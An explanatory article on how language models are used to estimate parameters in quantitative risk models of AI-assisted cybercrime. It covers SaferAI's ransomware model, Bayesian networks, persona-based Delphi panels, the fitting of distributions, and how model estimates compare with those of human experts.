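# Language models as estimators of parameters in AI risk models

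## What numbers does an AI risk model need, and why ask a language model for them?

A quantitative risk model breaks a harm into factors, assigns a number to each, and combines the numbers into a total such as expected damage per year. Engineers have long built such models for nuclear plants and aircraft, but they are new for AI. Most AI companies manage risk by testing what a system can do and adding safeguards once it crosses a capability threshold. This procedure doesn't include estimating how much harm would follow or how much the safeguards prevent.

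SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has tried to produce such estimates for cybercrime. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of AI-assisted attacks, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Nobody has measured most of a risk model's parameters, the numbers it takes as input. The team asked human experts to estimate them for one of the nine attacks and used a language model for all nine.

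Such an exercise involves two AI systems. The estimator model is the language model that answers the questions. The assessed model is the real or hypothetical system that the attackers are assumed to use.

### A ransomware model, factor by factor

The attack that went to human experts involves a criminal group of about ten people and a firm with 75 to 250 employees. The group breaks in through a flaw in an internet-facing application, copies the firm's data, encrypts its systems, and demands money both for the decryption key and for keeping the data private. It is an "affiliate", meaning that it uses ransomware from a specialist operator in return for a share of the takings. The harm has four factors:

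expected annual harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

For the baseline, in which attackers have no useful AI, Murray and colleagues calculate 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year from 128 successful attacks.

The figure of ten actors comes from a chain of rough fractions. It starts with an assumed 700 affiliates worldwide, of which 200 are taken to be organised groups of about ten. It then assumes that 40% of those groups target firms of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those enter through a software flaw. The 200 attempts a year are a compromise between three calculations, which give 150 based on staff time, 350 based on known successes, and 400 based on how often a gang needs a payout to stay together. Damage per success is $650,000 in recovery costs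 plus an average ransom of $165,000, which includes the 70% of victims who pay nothing.

| Baseline parameter | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Average ransom per success | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per success | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

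These ranges are so wide that, with the success probability held at 0.064, multiplying the values in the low column gives under $2 million a year, while the high column gives over $2.4 billion. This exaggerates the spread, because the factors are very unlikely to all be at the same extreme. The paper therefore uses Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws one value for each parameter from its distribution, multiplies them, and repeats this many thousands of times to get a distribution for the total. Probabilities have beta distributions, which stay between 0 and 1. Counts, such as the number of actors, and sums of money have a related distribution with lower bound *a*, upper bound *b* and most likely value *m*, whose mean is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6. A count that ranges from 1 to 40 and is most likely to be 10 has a mean of 13.5, so a higher upper bound raises the expected harm even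 if the most likely value doesn't change.

Scaled up to all affiliates, the baseline model implies about $600 million a year in ransom payments, compared with an industry figure of $813 million for 2024. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) report in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the SaferAI team also tested one of its expert reviewers. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the supporting reasons, and he objected to all three. This was only one reviewer, but the result suggests that a specialist can spot a bad baseline figure. The effect of AI is harder to review because there is far less history to compare it with.

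### Why probability tables grow

The 0.064 is itself a product of probabilities. SaferAI splits an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and keeps only the steps whose failure would make the whole attack fail. The ransomware model has eleven such steps. SaferAI treats two of them, scanning for targets and obtaining tools, as certain to succeed. The other nine have baseline probabilities of success between 50% (running malicious code on the victim's machines) and 90% (collecting the data, for instance), and their product is 0.064.

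The team combines these pieces in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node stands for an uncertain quantity and each arrow leads from one quantity to another that depends on it. The arrows never form a loop. A node's parents are the nodes that point to it. Each node with a limited set of states has a conditional probability table, which lists the probabilities of those states for every combination of its parents' states.

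Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation*, give the size of such a table. If the parents have *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ states and the node itself has *s*, the table needs

*s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ × (*s* − 1)

separate numbers. A yes/no event with two yes/no parents needs four. With *k* yes/no parents it needs 2ᵏ, which is 32 for five parents and 1,024 for ten. Data seldom stretch that far, since each row needs its own supply of observed cases. Modellers in other fields have the same trouble: in a review of environmental risk models that Drury and colleagues cite, 18 of 69 relied on expert judgement alone for their parameters and 41 more mixed judgement with data.

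The ransomware model avoids most of this growth because a single failed step ends the attack. Encrypting the victim's files is the last of the eleven steps, so a full table for it would have 1,024 rows, one for each pattern of success and failure in the ten earlier steps. Only the row in which all ten succeed matters. The experts therefore give one probability per step, assuming that every earlier step has succeeded.

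This saving has two drawbacks. The network gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds, but it is not suited to arbitrary questions, such as how likely one step is to succeed given success in another. It also has no arrow from the chance of success to the number of actors, although Murray and colleagues acknowledge in their methodology paper that one would expect more criminals to try an attack that works more often. If AI makes ransomware much more reliable, the missing arrow could matter more than an error in any single step.

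Modelers also have to judge how finely to divide an attack. Narrow questions are easier to reason about and to match to tests of AI ability, but broad questions let experts use what they know about how such attacks usually turn out, including by routes missing from the model. Experts who answer narrow questions may also each picture a different attack, in which case multiplying their answers gives an estimate that doesn't describe any of those attacks.

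### Tying each parameter to a capability level

SaferAI asks experts to estimate each parameter at several AI capability levels, because a single figure for "attackers with AI" would go out of date with the next release. Each level is defined by the hardest benchmark task that the assessed model can solve. An analyst can then look up a new system's benchmark result and use the matching estimates without consulting the experts again. The change in a parameter relative to the baseline is called the uplift.

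For each question, the experts estimate the parameter's value assuming that a given task is the hardest the AI can solve and that the attackers have full access to the AI. Murray and colleagues define "can solve" to mean that the model succeeds at the task more than nine times in ten, also succeeds at easier tasks, and mostly fails at harder ones. They also encourage the experts to think about what else a system with that level of skill could do.

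The tasks come from two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 "capture the flag" exercises, puzzles from security competitions in which the solver must break into a system or decode something to find a hidden string. It measures the difficulty of each exercise by the time the fastest human team needed. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people for reporting them, and an AI system has to detect, exploit or patch each one. It has no dependable measure of difficulty, so the SaferAI team had a language model rank the tasks in four different ways, merged the rankings, and compared part of the result with an expert's ordering. The best AI results the team used when it ran its risk models in late 2025 were 55% of tasks on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench.

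The team picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark, which gives five capability levels. In the network, the capability level is an additional parent node with five states, so each step needs five numbers instead of the one needed in the baseline.

Benchmark tasks may not reveal much about crime. Neither benchmark covers social engineering, the manipulation of people. The study used Cybench to estimate the size of the ransom because good encryption might strengthen the criminals' position in a negotiation, but it acknowledged that the ransom probably has little to do with either benchmark. Security experts disagree about the more technical steps as well. In an earlier pilot, one group thought an AI able to solve hard puzzles would transform gangs with modest skills. Another group thought the same AI would add little, because puzzles are isolated and tidy and real malware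 work is neither. An estimator model's answer to the same question also depends on an assumption about how well puzzle-solving carries over to real malware work, even if the model doesn't state it.

### Asking a panel of experts

Where data are missing, risk analysts use expert elicitation, a structured way to get numerical estimates from people who know the field. The oldest standard form is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts answer separately and give written reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, the experts revise their answers, and the cycle repeats until the answers settle. Anonymity is meant to keep a senior expert from swaying the rest of the group.

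SaferAI follows a later variant, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert studies the question and makes a private first estimate. The panel discusses these estimates, each expert privately makes a second one, and the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree. Each answer consists of four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between the two bounds. Letting experts set their own bounds and then say how much they trust them is supposed to reduce overconfidence.

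The March 2025 pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), applied the procedure to a single step of an attack on a large company, the creation of working malware. The researchers gave this step a baseline probability of success of 25%. They showed experts five Cybench tasks, which the fastest human teams had solved in anything from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, the experts had fifteen minutes to estimate the probability of success if that task were the hardest the AI could solve. Their answers implied that the AI systems available at the time raised the probability of success by 5 to 10 percentage points.

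The organisers invited twenty experts to estimate a single parameter. Eleven accepted, and seven answered every question. The organisers then discarded the responses of two who had misread the task. Participants wanted to know how well the company defended itself, how much time the criminals had, and whether "can solve" meant once or every time.

### What a full panel costs, and what a language model costs

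For the complete ransomware model, experts estimated ten factors: five technical steps, the chance that the victim pays, the number of actors, the attempts per actor, the ransom and the recovery cost. They were not asked about steps with a baseline of 85% or more, since AI could hardly improve on those. Each expert estimated every factor at five capability levels, making 50 estimates per round. Each estimate required four numbers, so over two rounds one expert supplied 400 numbers, along with written reasons.

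Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts for this panel, and nine accepted. According to the methodology paper, one risk model takes each expert up to a month of part-time work, and the experts need to know both AI and cybercrime. Eight more scenarios still needed estimates. Older industries have undertaken this sort of effort when the stakes justified it. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) cites a study of five American nuclear plants, published in 1990, for which several hundred experts estimated hundreds of parameters over several years. Unlike reactor designs, AI systems change too much over that period for such a slow process.

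So SaferAI used a language model to produce the estimates. An earlier 2025 study had given a model 50 short expert profiles and collected one estimate per profile. For its nine scenarios, SaferAI used only five personas, all cybersecurity specialists described in more detail, and ran them on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In 2026 Lorenz and Fritz, of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, tested the approach more systematically. As part of this work, they reran the ransomware elicitation with five personas and two rounds. The rerun took about 11 minutes and cost $10.94 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as the estimator model and $75.59 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

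That comparison somewhat overstates the language model's advantage. Lorenz and Fritz started from a finished scenario, with baseline figures, chosen tasks and question sheets that had taken people a lot of work to prepare. Their cost covers only answering the questions. Still, answering takes scarce experts weeks, and it is the part that grows with every new scenario and capability level. Because rerunning the model is cheap, researchers can also change an assumption and ask again, which organisers of a human panel can rarely afford.

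### Quantities that never resolve

The numbers are useful only if they are accurate, and their accuracy is unusually hard to check. Murray and colleagues regard their questions as a kind of forecasting and cite research in which language models gave reasonable probabilities for future events. Lorenz and Fritz distinguish forecasting from this kind of estimation. A forecast concerns something that people will eventually observe, such as whether a given hospital reports a ransomware attack before the end of next year, so anyone can score it once the date arrives. The probability that a certain kind of attacker succeeds against a certain kind of defence is a latent quantity, a rate that holds under stated assumptions and that nobody observes directly.

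Analysts can learn little about such a rate from individual attacks. Ten failures in ten attempts would happen 82% of the time if the true chance of success were 2%, 52% of the time if it were 6.4%, and 20% of the time if it were 15%, so they would not rule out any of these values. Analysts usually cannot observe even ten attempts, because criminals do not publish their failures. The SaferAI team found hardly any data on unsuccessful attempts. The conditions in the question are also artificial, since no real gang works with an AI whose skill stops exactly at the third of five benchmark tasks.

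A risk model's total is a little easier to test than its individual parameters. Murray and colleagues argue that if a model implies a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly loss figures do not move, something in the model is wrong. But the loss figures would not show which parameter is wrong, and they arrive only after the decisions the model was meant to inform. A good forecasting record is therefore indirect evidence that a language model can estimate these parameters, since it shows some skill with probabilities, but on questions of a different kind. Lorenz and Fritz look for evidence closer to the task by asking the same language models for quantities that resemble the latent parameters but have known values, such as how often a particular AI system solves the tasks in Cybench.

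## How is an estimate obtained from a language model?

Most researchers in this field describe a situation to the estimator model, ask for a number, and use the number it writes. Their procedures differ in how much analysis they require from the model first and in whether they show it other answers before it gives its final one. They then have to convert the answer into a distribution, because a risk model works with distributions and the estimator model gives only a best guess and a range.

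### SaferAI's two prompts

SaferAI sends the estimator model two prompts for each estimate. The first concerns only the benchmark task that defines the capability level. Benchmarks often describe a task in a sentence or a short paragraph, which gives little basis for judging what else an AI that can solve it could do. Murray and colleagues therefore have the model break the task into steps and judge its difficulty, using the fastest human team's time if the benchmark records one. The model also lists other tasks that such an AI could probably do, and the simplest tasks that it would probably still fail.

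The second prompt combines this analysis with a description of the attackers, the target, the step of the attack and its baseline value. The model has to estimate the attackers' average success rate at that step if the benchmark task were the hardest one their AI could solve reliably. It works through five stages:

1. It restates the analysis of the task and may reject parts of it.
2. It sets the lowest and highest plausible success rates.
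3. It weighs the arguments and picks a number.
4. It criticises that number and tests it against real-world expectations.
5. It gives a final estimate.

The model critiques its estimate by comparing it with the baseline as both a ratio and a difference. A rise in the attackers' success from 5% to 15% can look modest as a difference of ten percentage points but dramatic as a tripling. The model must then answer "Wait, does this actually make sense?" and may revise anything it has written. Like a human expert, it gives four numbers and a short rationale.

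Murray and colleagues also give the model standing instructions to avoid round numbers and words like "roughly", and to treat the date as June 2025. They tell it that it has been overconfident in the past, whatever its actual record, and remind it that AI errors slow attackers down and make failure more likely. Such remarks can shift the answer as well as the reasoning. The one about overconfidence may lead the model to give wider ranges, and the one about errors may lead it to estimate a smaller uplift.

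Murray and colleagues gave the estimator model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ten tasks from each benchmark, while the human experts had time for only five. Each prompt covers a single capability level, so the procedure does not ensure that the estimates rise as the assessed model becomes more capable.

### Five personas, one answer each

The model answers every question five times, each time with a different persona in its instructions: a defensive security specialist, a malware reverse engineer, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a security compliance officer. Each persona includes the expert's background, way of working and leanings. The personas are meant to reproduce the variety of views on a human panel.

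Personas are limited substitutes for people. All five run on the same model, so a description can change which knowledge the model uses, but it can't supply a fact that the model lacks. Some descriptions also contain part of the answer. The defensive specialist's profile includes a "bias" towards conservative estimates of what attackers can do, so a low number from that persona may just reflect the instruction. Lorenz and Fritz, who adapted the same five personas, found that replacing them with five identical "superforecasters" changed the average only slightly.

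Estimates also vary by chance. SaferAI sets the estimator model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to 1.0. At that setting, the model picks each word as often as its own probabilities imply, whereas near zero it would almost always pick the most likely one. The same prompt can therefore produce different numbers on different runs. One answer per persona is not enough to tell whether two personas disagree because of their descriptions or by chance, which would take several runs of each.

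SaferAI takes the arithmetic mean of the five best guesses as the panel's estimate and stops after one round. In early experiments, combining the estimates and running another round did not significantly change their quality. This result is a weak reason to drop the second round, since quality is hard to judge when nobody can observe the true value, but dropping it halves the number of calls. A human cybersecurity expert then reviewed all the uplift values to catch implausible ones.

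### A panel and a mediator made of language models

Lorenz and Fritz keep the second round. In their procedure, Scalable Delphi, language models play the panelists and also the mediator who passes information between them. The estimate of panelist *j* in round *r* is

*q*ⱼ,ᵣ = *M*(*Q*, *E*, *π*ⱼ, *F*ᵣ₋₁)

where *M* is the estimator model, *Q* the question, *E* the evidence supplied with it, *π*ⱼ the panelist's persona, and *F*ᵣ₋₁ the feedback from the previous round. In the first round there is no feedback. Within a round, the panelists' instructions differ only in the persona.

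The rounds follow the Delphi method. The mediator's anonymous summary gives statistics, the main arguments for higher and lower values, and the points of agreement and disagreement, but it does not recommend a figure. Panelists then revise or confirm their estimates and briefly explain why. Lorenz and Fritz reran SaferAI's March 2025 pilot on malware this way, using 55 calls to GPT-5.1 that cost $1.69 in total. Each of the five capability levels took 11 calls: five for first estimates, one for the summary and five for second estimates.

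In these reruns, the panelists can see their own answers to earlier questions, as human experts could. This helps them stay consistent, but an early mistake can also affect later answers. Researchers who care more about independence can ask each question without showing the earlier answers.

Mediation can also make a panel's estimates worse. In the rerun of the ransomware study, five personas on Claude Opus 4.1 estimated the average ransom at the lowest capability level. Four answered between $170,000 and $180,000, and one answered $575,000. The question sheet left it unclear whether victims who pay nothing count towards the average, and the persona with the high answer had left them out, as the human experts did. The mediator then reported that one estimate was notably higher than the rest. Although the estimates were anonymous, the persona cut its figure to $275,000 and gave as its reason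 that it was an outlier. The corresponding persona on GPT-5.1 kept its high figure and suggested that the others were mixing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

Lorenz and Fritz combine the panelists' final answers by taking the mean for single values such as success rates, and the median where the answers are skewed. If five panelists put the number of attackers at 20, 25, 27, 30 and 150, the mean is about 50 and the median is 27. The median limits the effect of one extreme answer, but expected harm depends on the mean, so the median will understate it if the panelist who said 150 has good reason for that answer.

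They use a third method, equal-weight pooling, for their rerun of a 2019 study in which specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. Each panelist gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. The method, which comes from the risk analyst Roger Cooke, turns each panelist's percentiles into a distribution and averages the distributions. This preserves disagreement between panelists. If one is sure that a value is near 20 and another is sure that it is near 200, pooling gives a distribution with a peak near each value, whereas averaging their percentiles would give a narrow range around 110, which neither believes.

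### Filling in a probability table directly

SaferAI's attack models need only one row of each conditional probability table, but other Bayesian networks need every row. Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, asked language models to fill in the complete tables of eighty published networks, in fields from medicine to finance. They gave the models the structure of each network and a short description of every node.

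The researchers asked for estimates in two ways. In the first, they requested a whole row of probabilities at once, such as those of low, medium and high damage given a certain kind of attack. In the second, they asked about each state separately and then rescaled the answers to add up to one. For example, answers of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 add up to 1.2, so dividing each by 1.2 gives 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25.

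Asking for the whole row at once takes fewer questions, but a language model writes from left to right, so each number depends on those already written and a poor first number can distort the rest. Asking for each number separately avoids this, and it gave estimates closer to the published tables for most of the models tested. However, a yes/no event with ten yes/no parents has 1,024 rows, so this method would take 2,048 questions.

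Nafar and colleagues also show how to combine the model's answer with data. They treat the answer as if it were a number of past observations, called pseudocounts. If the model gives state *i* the probability *q*ᵢ and the data contain *c*ᵢ cases of it, the combined estimate is

*p*ᵢ = (*αq*ᵢ + *c*ᵢ) / (*α* + total number of cases)

The researcher chooses *α*, the number of real observations that the model's estimate counts as. Suppose the model puts an attacker's chance of success at 30%, *α* is 10, and four out of five recorded attempts succeeded. The combined estimate is (3 + 4) / (10 + 5), or 47%, which is between the model's 30% and the data's 80%. As records accumulate, they gradually outweigh the model's estimate. Most steps of a cyberattack have hardly any records, so the combined estimate would be almost the same as the model's.

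Qiu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, ask for smaller pieces and leave the final probability to a formula. Their system decides between two competing outcomes, mostly in everyday planning and fact-checking. The language model lists many considerations that could favour either outcome and picks out those that apply to the case at hand. For each one, it estimates how likely the first outcome is given that consideration alone. A naive Bayes model, which treats the considerations as independent pieces of evidence, then combines the estimates. Starting from even odds, two considerations that each point to the first outcome with 70% probability give

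(0.7 × 0.7) / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.84

and a third raises the result to 0.93. But if all three restate the same point in different words, the answer should have stayed at 0.70. A language model asked for a long list of considerations will easily produce such repeats. Qiu and colleagues therefore build a second Bayesian network, in which the model groups related considerations under a common cause, and take a weighted average of the two results.

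### Three ways to read a probability from a model

All of these procedures rely on stated numbers: the model writes "0.35" and the researcher uses 0.35. There are two main alternatives.

One way to get an estimate is to look at the probability the model assigns to the answer words. Before it writes each word, a language model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. A researcher can ask a yes/no question, read off the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and rescale them to add up to one. These probabilities measure how likely the model is to give each answer, which is different from the uncertainty it would describe if asked. Suppose a model has learned that about 20% of smokers develop a certain disease, and it is asked whether a particular smoker will develop it. "No" is the better answer, so the model may put 99% of its probability on "no", even though it has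 learned that the risk is about 20%.

Nafar and colleagues found that answer-word probabilities did worse than random numbers at reproducing the published tables. Qiu and colleagues tested them on a different task, in which the model judged which of two circumstances better supports an outcome, or whether both support it equally. On three models, answer-word probabilities scored about 0.45 out of 1, stated numbers scored between 0.43 and 0.47, and guessing scored 0.33. So answer-word probabilities may be good enough for ranking two cases, even where they are useless as estimates of how often something happens. They also work only for questions with a few fixed answers, so they can't be used to estimate the number of attackers or the size of a ransom.

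The other alternative is repeated sampling, where the researcher asks the same question many times and counts or averages the answers. Counting the share of "yes" answers has the same flaw as reading word probabilities. A model that puts an attack's chance of success at 60% may answer "yes" on every run, because "yes" is more likely to be correct. Averaging repeated stated numbers makes more sense because it reduces the effect of chance, but an error that the model makes on every run remains in the average.

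Voting works better for choosing than for estimating. Qiu and colleagues use it to decide which considerations apply to a case. They repeat the question and keep the considerations that the model selects often enough. If each answer is right with probability *p*, and *p* is above one half, the chance that the majority is wrong after *m* independent queries is at most exp(−2*m*(*p* − 0.5)²). With *p* at 0.7, this bound is 14% for 25 queries and 0.03% for 100. If *p* is below one half, more queries make a wrong majority more likely.

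It is also unclear whether a model should reason before it states a number. In Qiu and colleagues' test, asking for step-by-step reasoning first lowered the score to between 0.31 and 0.34, about the level of guessing. Nafar and colleagues found that leaving out the reasoning made no difference across their eighty networks. Neither test used a prompt like SaferAI's, which is long and includes a detailed scenario and baseline. Still, the five stages may be useful mainly because they give a human reviewer a rationale to check, rather than because they improve the number.

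### From an answer to a distribution

At the highest capability level, Lorenz and Fritz's GPT-5.1 panel gave a median of 27 for the number of actors in the ransomware model, compared with a baseline of 10. Suppose that one panelist makes 27 its best guess, with 10 as the lowest plausible value and 80 as the highest. The distribution that SaferAI uses for counts and sums of money is called PERT, and it is a beta distribution stretched to run between two bounds. The simplest treatment takes the panelist's three numbers as the lower bound, the most likely value and the upper bound. The mean is then

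(10 + 4 × 27 + 80) / 6 = 33

This is 22% above the best guess, and it raises expected harm by the same proportion.

SaferAI's actual method uses the panelist's stated confidence. A panelist who is 90% confident in the range from 10 to 80 leaves a 10% chance that the true value lies outside it, so 10 and 80 can't be absolute limits. Murray and colleagues treat them as percentiles and have a computer search for the bounds that fit best. If the remaining 10% splits evenly between the two sides, the fitted bounds are about 3 and 128, and the mean rises to about 40. The same three numbers give 33 or 40 actors depending on how the analyst interprets the range. Lower confidence would raise the upper bound further, so the stated confidence directly affects the estimated harm, even though it may be the panelist's least well-supported answer.

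For probabilities, SaferAI uses an ordinary beta distribution, which has two parameters. The panelist's answer specifies the curve's peak and two percentiles, and two parameters usually can't match all three exactly. For example, if the best guess is 60% with a 90% range from 40% to 80%, a beta distribution with parameters 10 and 7 comes close. It peaks at 60%, has 90% of its weight between about 39% and 77%, and has a mean of 10/17, or about 59%.

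The fitted mean is therefore slightly below the best guess for probabilities above one half, and above it for counts with a long upper tail. A difference of one percentage point in a single step compounds because attack models multiply the probabilities of many steps. If nine steps had this distribution, the product of the means would be about 16% lower than the product of the best guesses.

Murray and colleagues ask for the most likely value because research on human experts suggests that people tend to report it anyway, and report it more accurately than an average. They fit a distribution before combining estimates across experts and parameters, because combining the most likely values directly is statistically unsound. The assumption that a language model's best guess is also a most likely value, rather than an average or something less definite, is carried over from people.

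### Sampling one panelist at a time

Once all the answers are distributions, Monte Carlo simulation combines them into a total. The analyst still has to decide how to treat disagreement between panelists. Suppose one panelist expects 20 actors with a 10% chance of success, another expects 80 actors with a 40% chance, and each actor makes one attempt. The first panelist's numbers imply 2 successful attacks and the second's imply 32, an average of 17. Averaging each parameter across the panel first gives 50 actors with a 25% chance, or 12.5 successful attacks. Drawing each parameter from a randomly chosen panelist also gives 12.5 on average, because it sometimes pairs one panelist's number of actors with the other's chance of success.

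Each run of SaferAI's simulation starts from a given capability level, picks one panelist at random, and draws all the parameters from that panelist's distributions. The results of many runs form a mixture of the panelists' views of the total harm. Keeping each panelist's answers together matters when panelists who give high values for one parameter also give high values for others, as they probably will if they disagree about how useful AI is to criminals in general. Averaging the panelists' answers for each parameter first would then understate both the expected harm and the chance of a very bad outcome.

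The simulation draws uncertain rates, such as the chance that an attempt succeeds, and multiplies them. It doesn't simulate which attacks succeed in a particular year or how large each loss is, so the spread of the results shows how unsure the panel is about average harm. Actual yearly losses would vary more. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates the total risk where a few rare attacks cause most of the damage, and they recommend modelling such extreme cases separately.

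## How closely do language models match human experts on AI-enabled cyber risk?

Researchers have compared estimator models with human panels on both of SaferAI's elicitations, the malware pilot and the ransomware study. In each case, the models came close to at least some of the experts on most probabilities. They often differed widely from the experts on counts, such as the number of attackers, which have no natural upper limit. Some models gave lower counts than the experts, and one gave far higher ones. Expected harm is calculated by multiplying probabilities and counts, so two panels can agree on the probabilities and still disagree greatly about the expected harm.

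### Nine experts and five personas

SaferAI made the first comparison, between the nine experts on its ransomware panel and five personas it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Murray and colleagues report that the personas' probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. The personas' estimates of quantities were often lower than the experts', by as much as 70%.

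The agreement on probabilities is weaker evidence than it looks, because both panels saw the baseline values, which left them limited room to disagree. Without AI, a gang that has reached the last step encrypts the victim's files 80% of the time. If both panels think AI won't lower that rate, their answers must lie between 80% and 100%, so the lower can't be more than 20% below the higher. The other four technical steps have baselines between 50% and 70%, which leaves more room. The chance that the victim pays has a baseline of 30%, which leaves the most room, and it was also one of the probabilities on which the experts disagreed most.

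Counts, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit, and the experts' estimates of them varied much more from person to person than their probability estimates did. This variation grew as the assessed model became more capable. So the personas differed most from the experts on the questions where the experts disagreed most.

Murray and colleagues then ran both sets of answers through the risk model at two capability levels. One represents the best AI systems of autumn 2025, and the other an AI that can solve the hardest of the chosen benchmark tasks. At both levels, the experts' answers implied a much larger increase in expected harm than the language models' did, sometimes more than ten times as large.

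At the lower level, the comparison is inexact. The experts had estimated fewer tasks than the personas, so the task that best matched real systems differed between the panels. On Cybench, the experts' figures assumed an AI whose hardest task took the fastest human team 11 minutes, while the personas' figures assumed a 43-minute task. On BountyBench, the personas' task was slightly easier than the experts'. The harder Cybench task should have raised the personas' total, but their total was still lower. At the higher level, both panels had the same tasks, so a difference in tasks can't explain the gap there.

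The experts' total also rose steadily with the difficulty of the tasks, while the personas' total sometimes fell. A fall makes no sense under the terms of the question, since an AI that solves the harder task can also solve the easier ones. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model may have responded to how relevant a task was to the step in question, or may have judged difficulty more accurately than they had in their own ranking. They also note that the experts saw all the tasks together, which may have encouraged them to give rising answers. The experts had lapses too. One gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account, and another gave the same answer for every task on one factor.

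Because of the low counts, Murray and colleagues warn that their language-model estimates of total risk may be systematically too low. They have no other estimates of total risk for the other eight scenarios.

### The malware pilot with two other models

Lorenz and Fritz reran the March 2025 pilot, on attackers' chance of creating working malware, with both GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. The human experts had worked in two groups, A and B, which Lorenz and Fritz treat as separate panels. To measure how far apart two panels are, they take the absolute difference between the panels' average answers at each of the five levels, then average those differences.

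| Panels compared | Average gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and human panel A | 5.0 |
| Opus 4.1 and human panel A | 12.8 |
| Human panels A and B | 16.6 |

All four panels gave similar answers for the easiest task, from 27% to 34%. For the hardest, their answers ranged from 38% to 82%.

GPT-5.1 was thus closer to panel A than panel B was. But panels A and B were 16.6 points apart, so GPT-5.1, at 5.0 points from A, was at least 11.6 points from B. Opus 4.1 tended to answer higher than panel A, and panel A higher than panel B, so Opus was about 29 points from B if that order held at every level. Panel A took puzzle-solving as a good sign of skill at real malware work, and GPT-5.1's figures would have looked too high if the experts had included a few more people who doubted this.

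The human panels were also very small. From the third task on, panel A's average came from three people and panel B's from two, according to the individual estimates that Murray and colleagues published. The members of each panel had heard one another's arguments before giving their final answers. One member of panel B lowered their estimate of the chance of success on the easiest task from 75% to 30%, and a member of panel A raised theirs on the fourth task from 40% to 55%. The panels' averages were 28% and 27% on the easiest task but 58% and 33% on the fourth. The 16.6 points may therefore be due in large part to how the two discussions happened to go, and they are a lenient standard for judging a language model.

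A gap of 5 points is also not hard to achieve. The question gives the starting value of 25%, and the order of the tasks suggests that the answers should rise. Someone who answered 30% for the easiest task and added 10 points for each harder one would have differed from panel A by about 4 points on average over the first four tasks. Such a rule is easy to find with hindsight, but applying it takes no knowledge of malware.

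In the third task, "Unbreakable", the solver has to get past restrictions on what a Python program will accept as input. The fastest human team took just over two hours. The language-model panels estimated the attackers' chance of success at 51% and 61%, and the human panels at 39% and 30%. Panel A's estimate was slightly lower than its estimate for the previous task, which the fastest team had solved in 42 minutes. Some experts thought the long solving time was misleading. One considered the task more tedious than creative and noted that there is a large literature on this kind of trick.

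Lorenz and Fritz suggest that the inflated solving time may explain the models' higher estimates. If so, the estimator models lacked the experts' sense of which puzzles resemble an attacker's work. GPT-5.1's low average gap from panel A obscures how far apart they were on this task, which accounts for at least 12 of the 25 points that its five gaps add up to.

### The ransomware study with the same two models

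Lorenz and Fritz compare medians instead of averages in their rerun of the ransomware study. Both language-model panels again gave probabilities close to the experts'. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the ambiguous question about the average ransom, the first-round medians at the highest capability level were $700,000 for GPT-5.1, $750,000 for the experts and $1 million for Opus 4.1.

The counts came out very differently. These are the second-round medians for an AI at the highest level:

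| Parameter | Baseline | GPT-5.1 | Human experts | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 10 | 27 | 30 | 175 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 200 | 310 | 400 | 900 |

GPT-5.1's estimates were 10% below the experts' for the number of actors and 23% below for attempts. Opus 4.1's estimates were nearly six times the experts' for the number of actors and more than twice theirs for attempts.

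The baseline assumes only about 200 organised ransomware gangs in total. For 175 gangs to use this one attack on small firms, nearly all the existing gangs would have to adopt it, or many new ones would have to form. The human experts discussed both possibilities. Some argued that technical skill is not the main barrier to entry, since LockBit, once the most active ransomware operator, asked its affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought that new gangs could work without an operator by using old, publicly available ransomware code. Some countered that a gang needs a known name for its threats to be credible.

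The two language models gave much the same written reasons, which do little to explain why their numbers differ. At the highest level, every second-round rationale from both models mentioned some limit other than skill, such as law enforcement or a saturated market. GPT-5.1 described the AI as a "near-senior automated exploit assistant" and raised the number of actors to 2.7 times the baseline. Opus 4.1 wrote of the "democratisation of technical aspects" and raised it to almost 18 times the baseline. The two panels were already this far apart in the first round, so the mediator's summary did not cause the difference.

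Lorenz and Fritz looked for a more general link between the rationales and the estimates. They had another language model label 1,862 human and machine rationales for eleven patterns of reasoning, such as citing the baseline or naming a technical limit. After controlling for the panel and the factor being estimated, these patterns explained only about 2% more of the variation in estimated uplift. A reviewer who read only the rationales would probably struggle to tell which panel had answered 27 and which 175.

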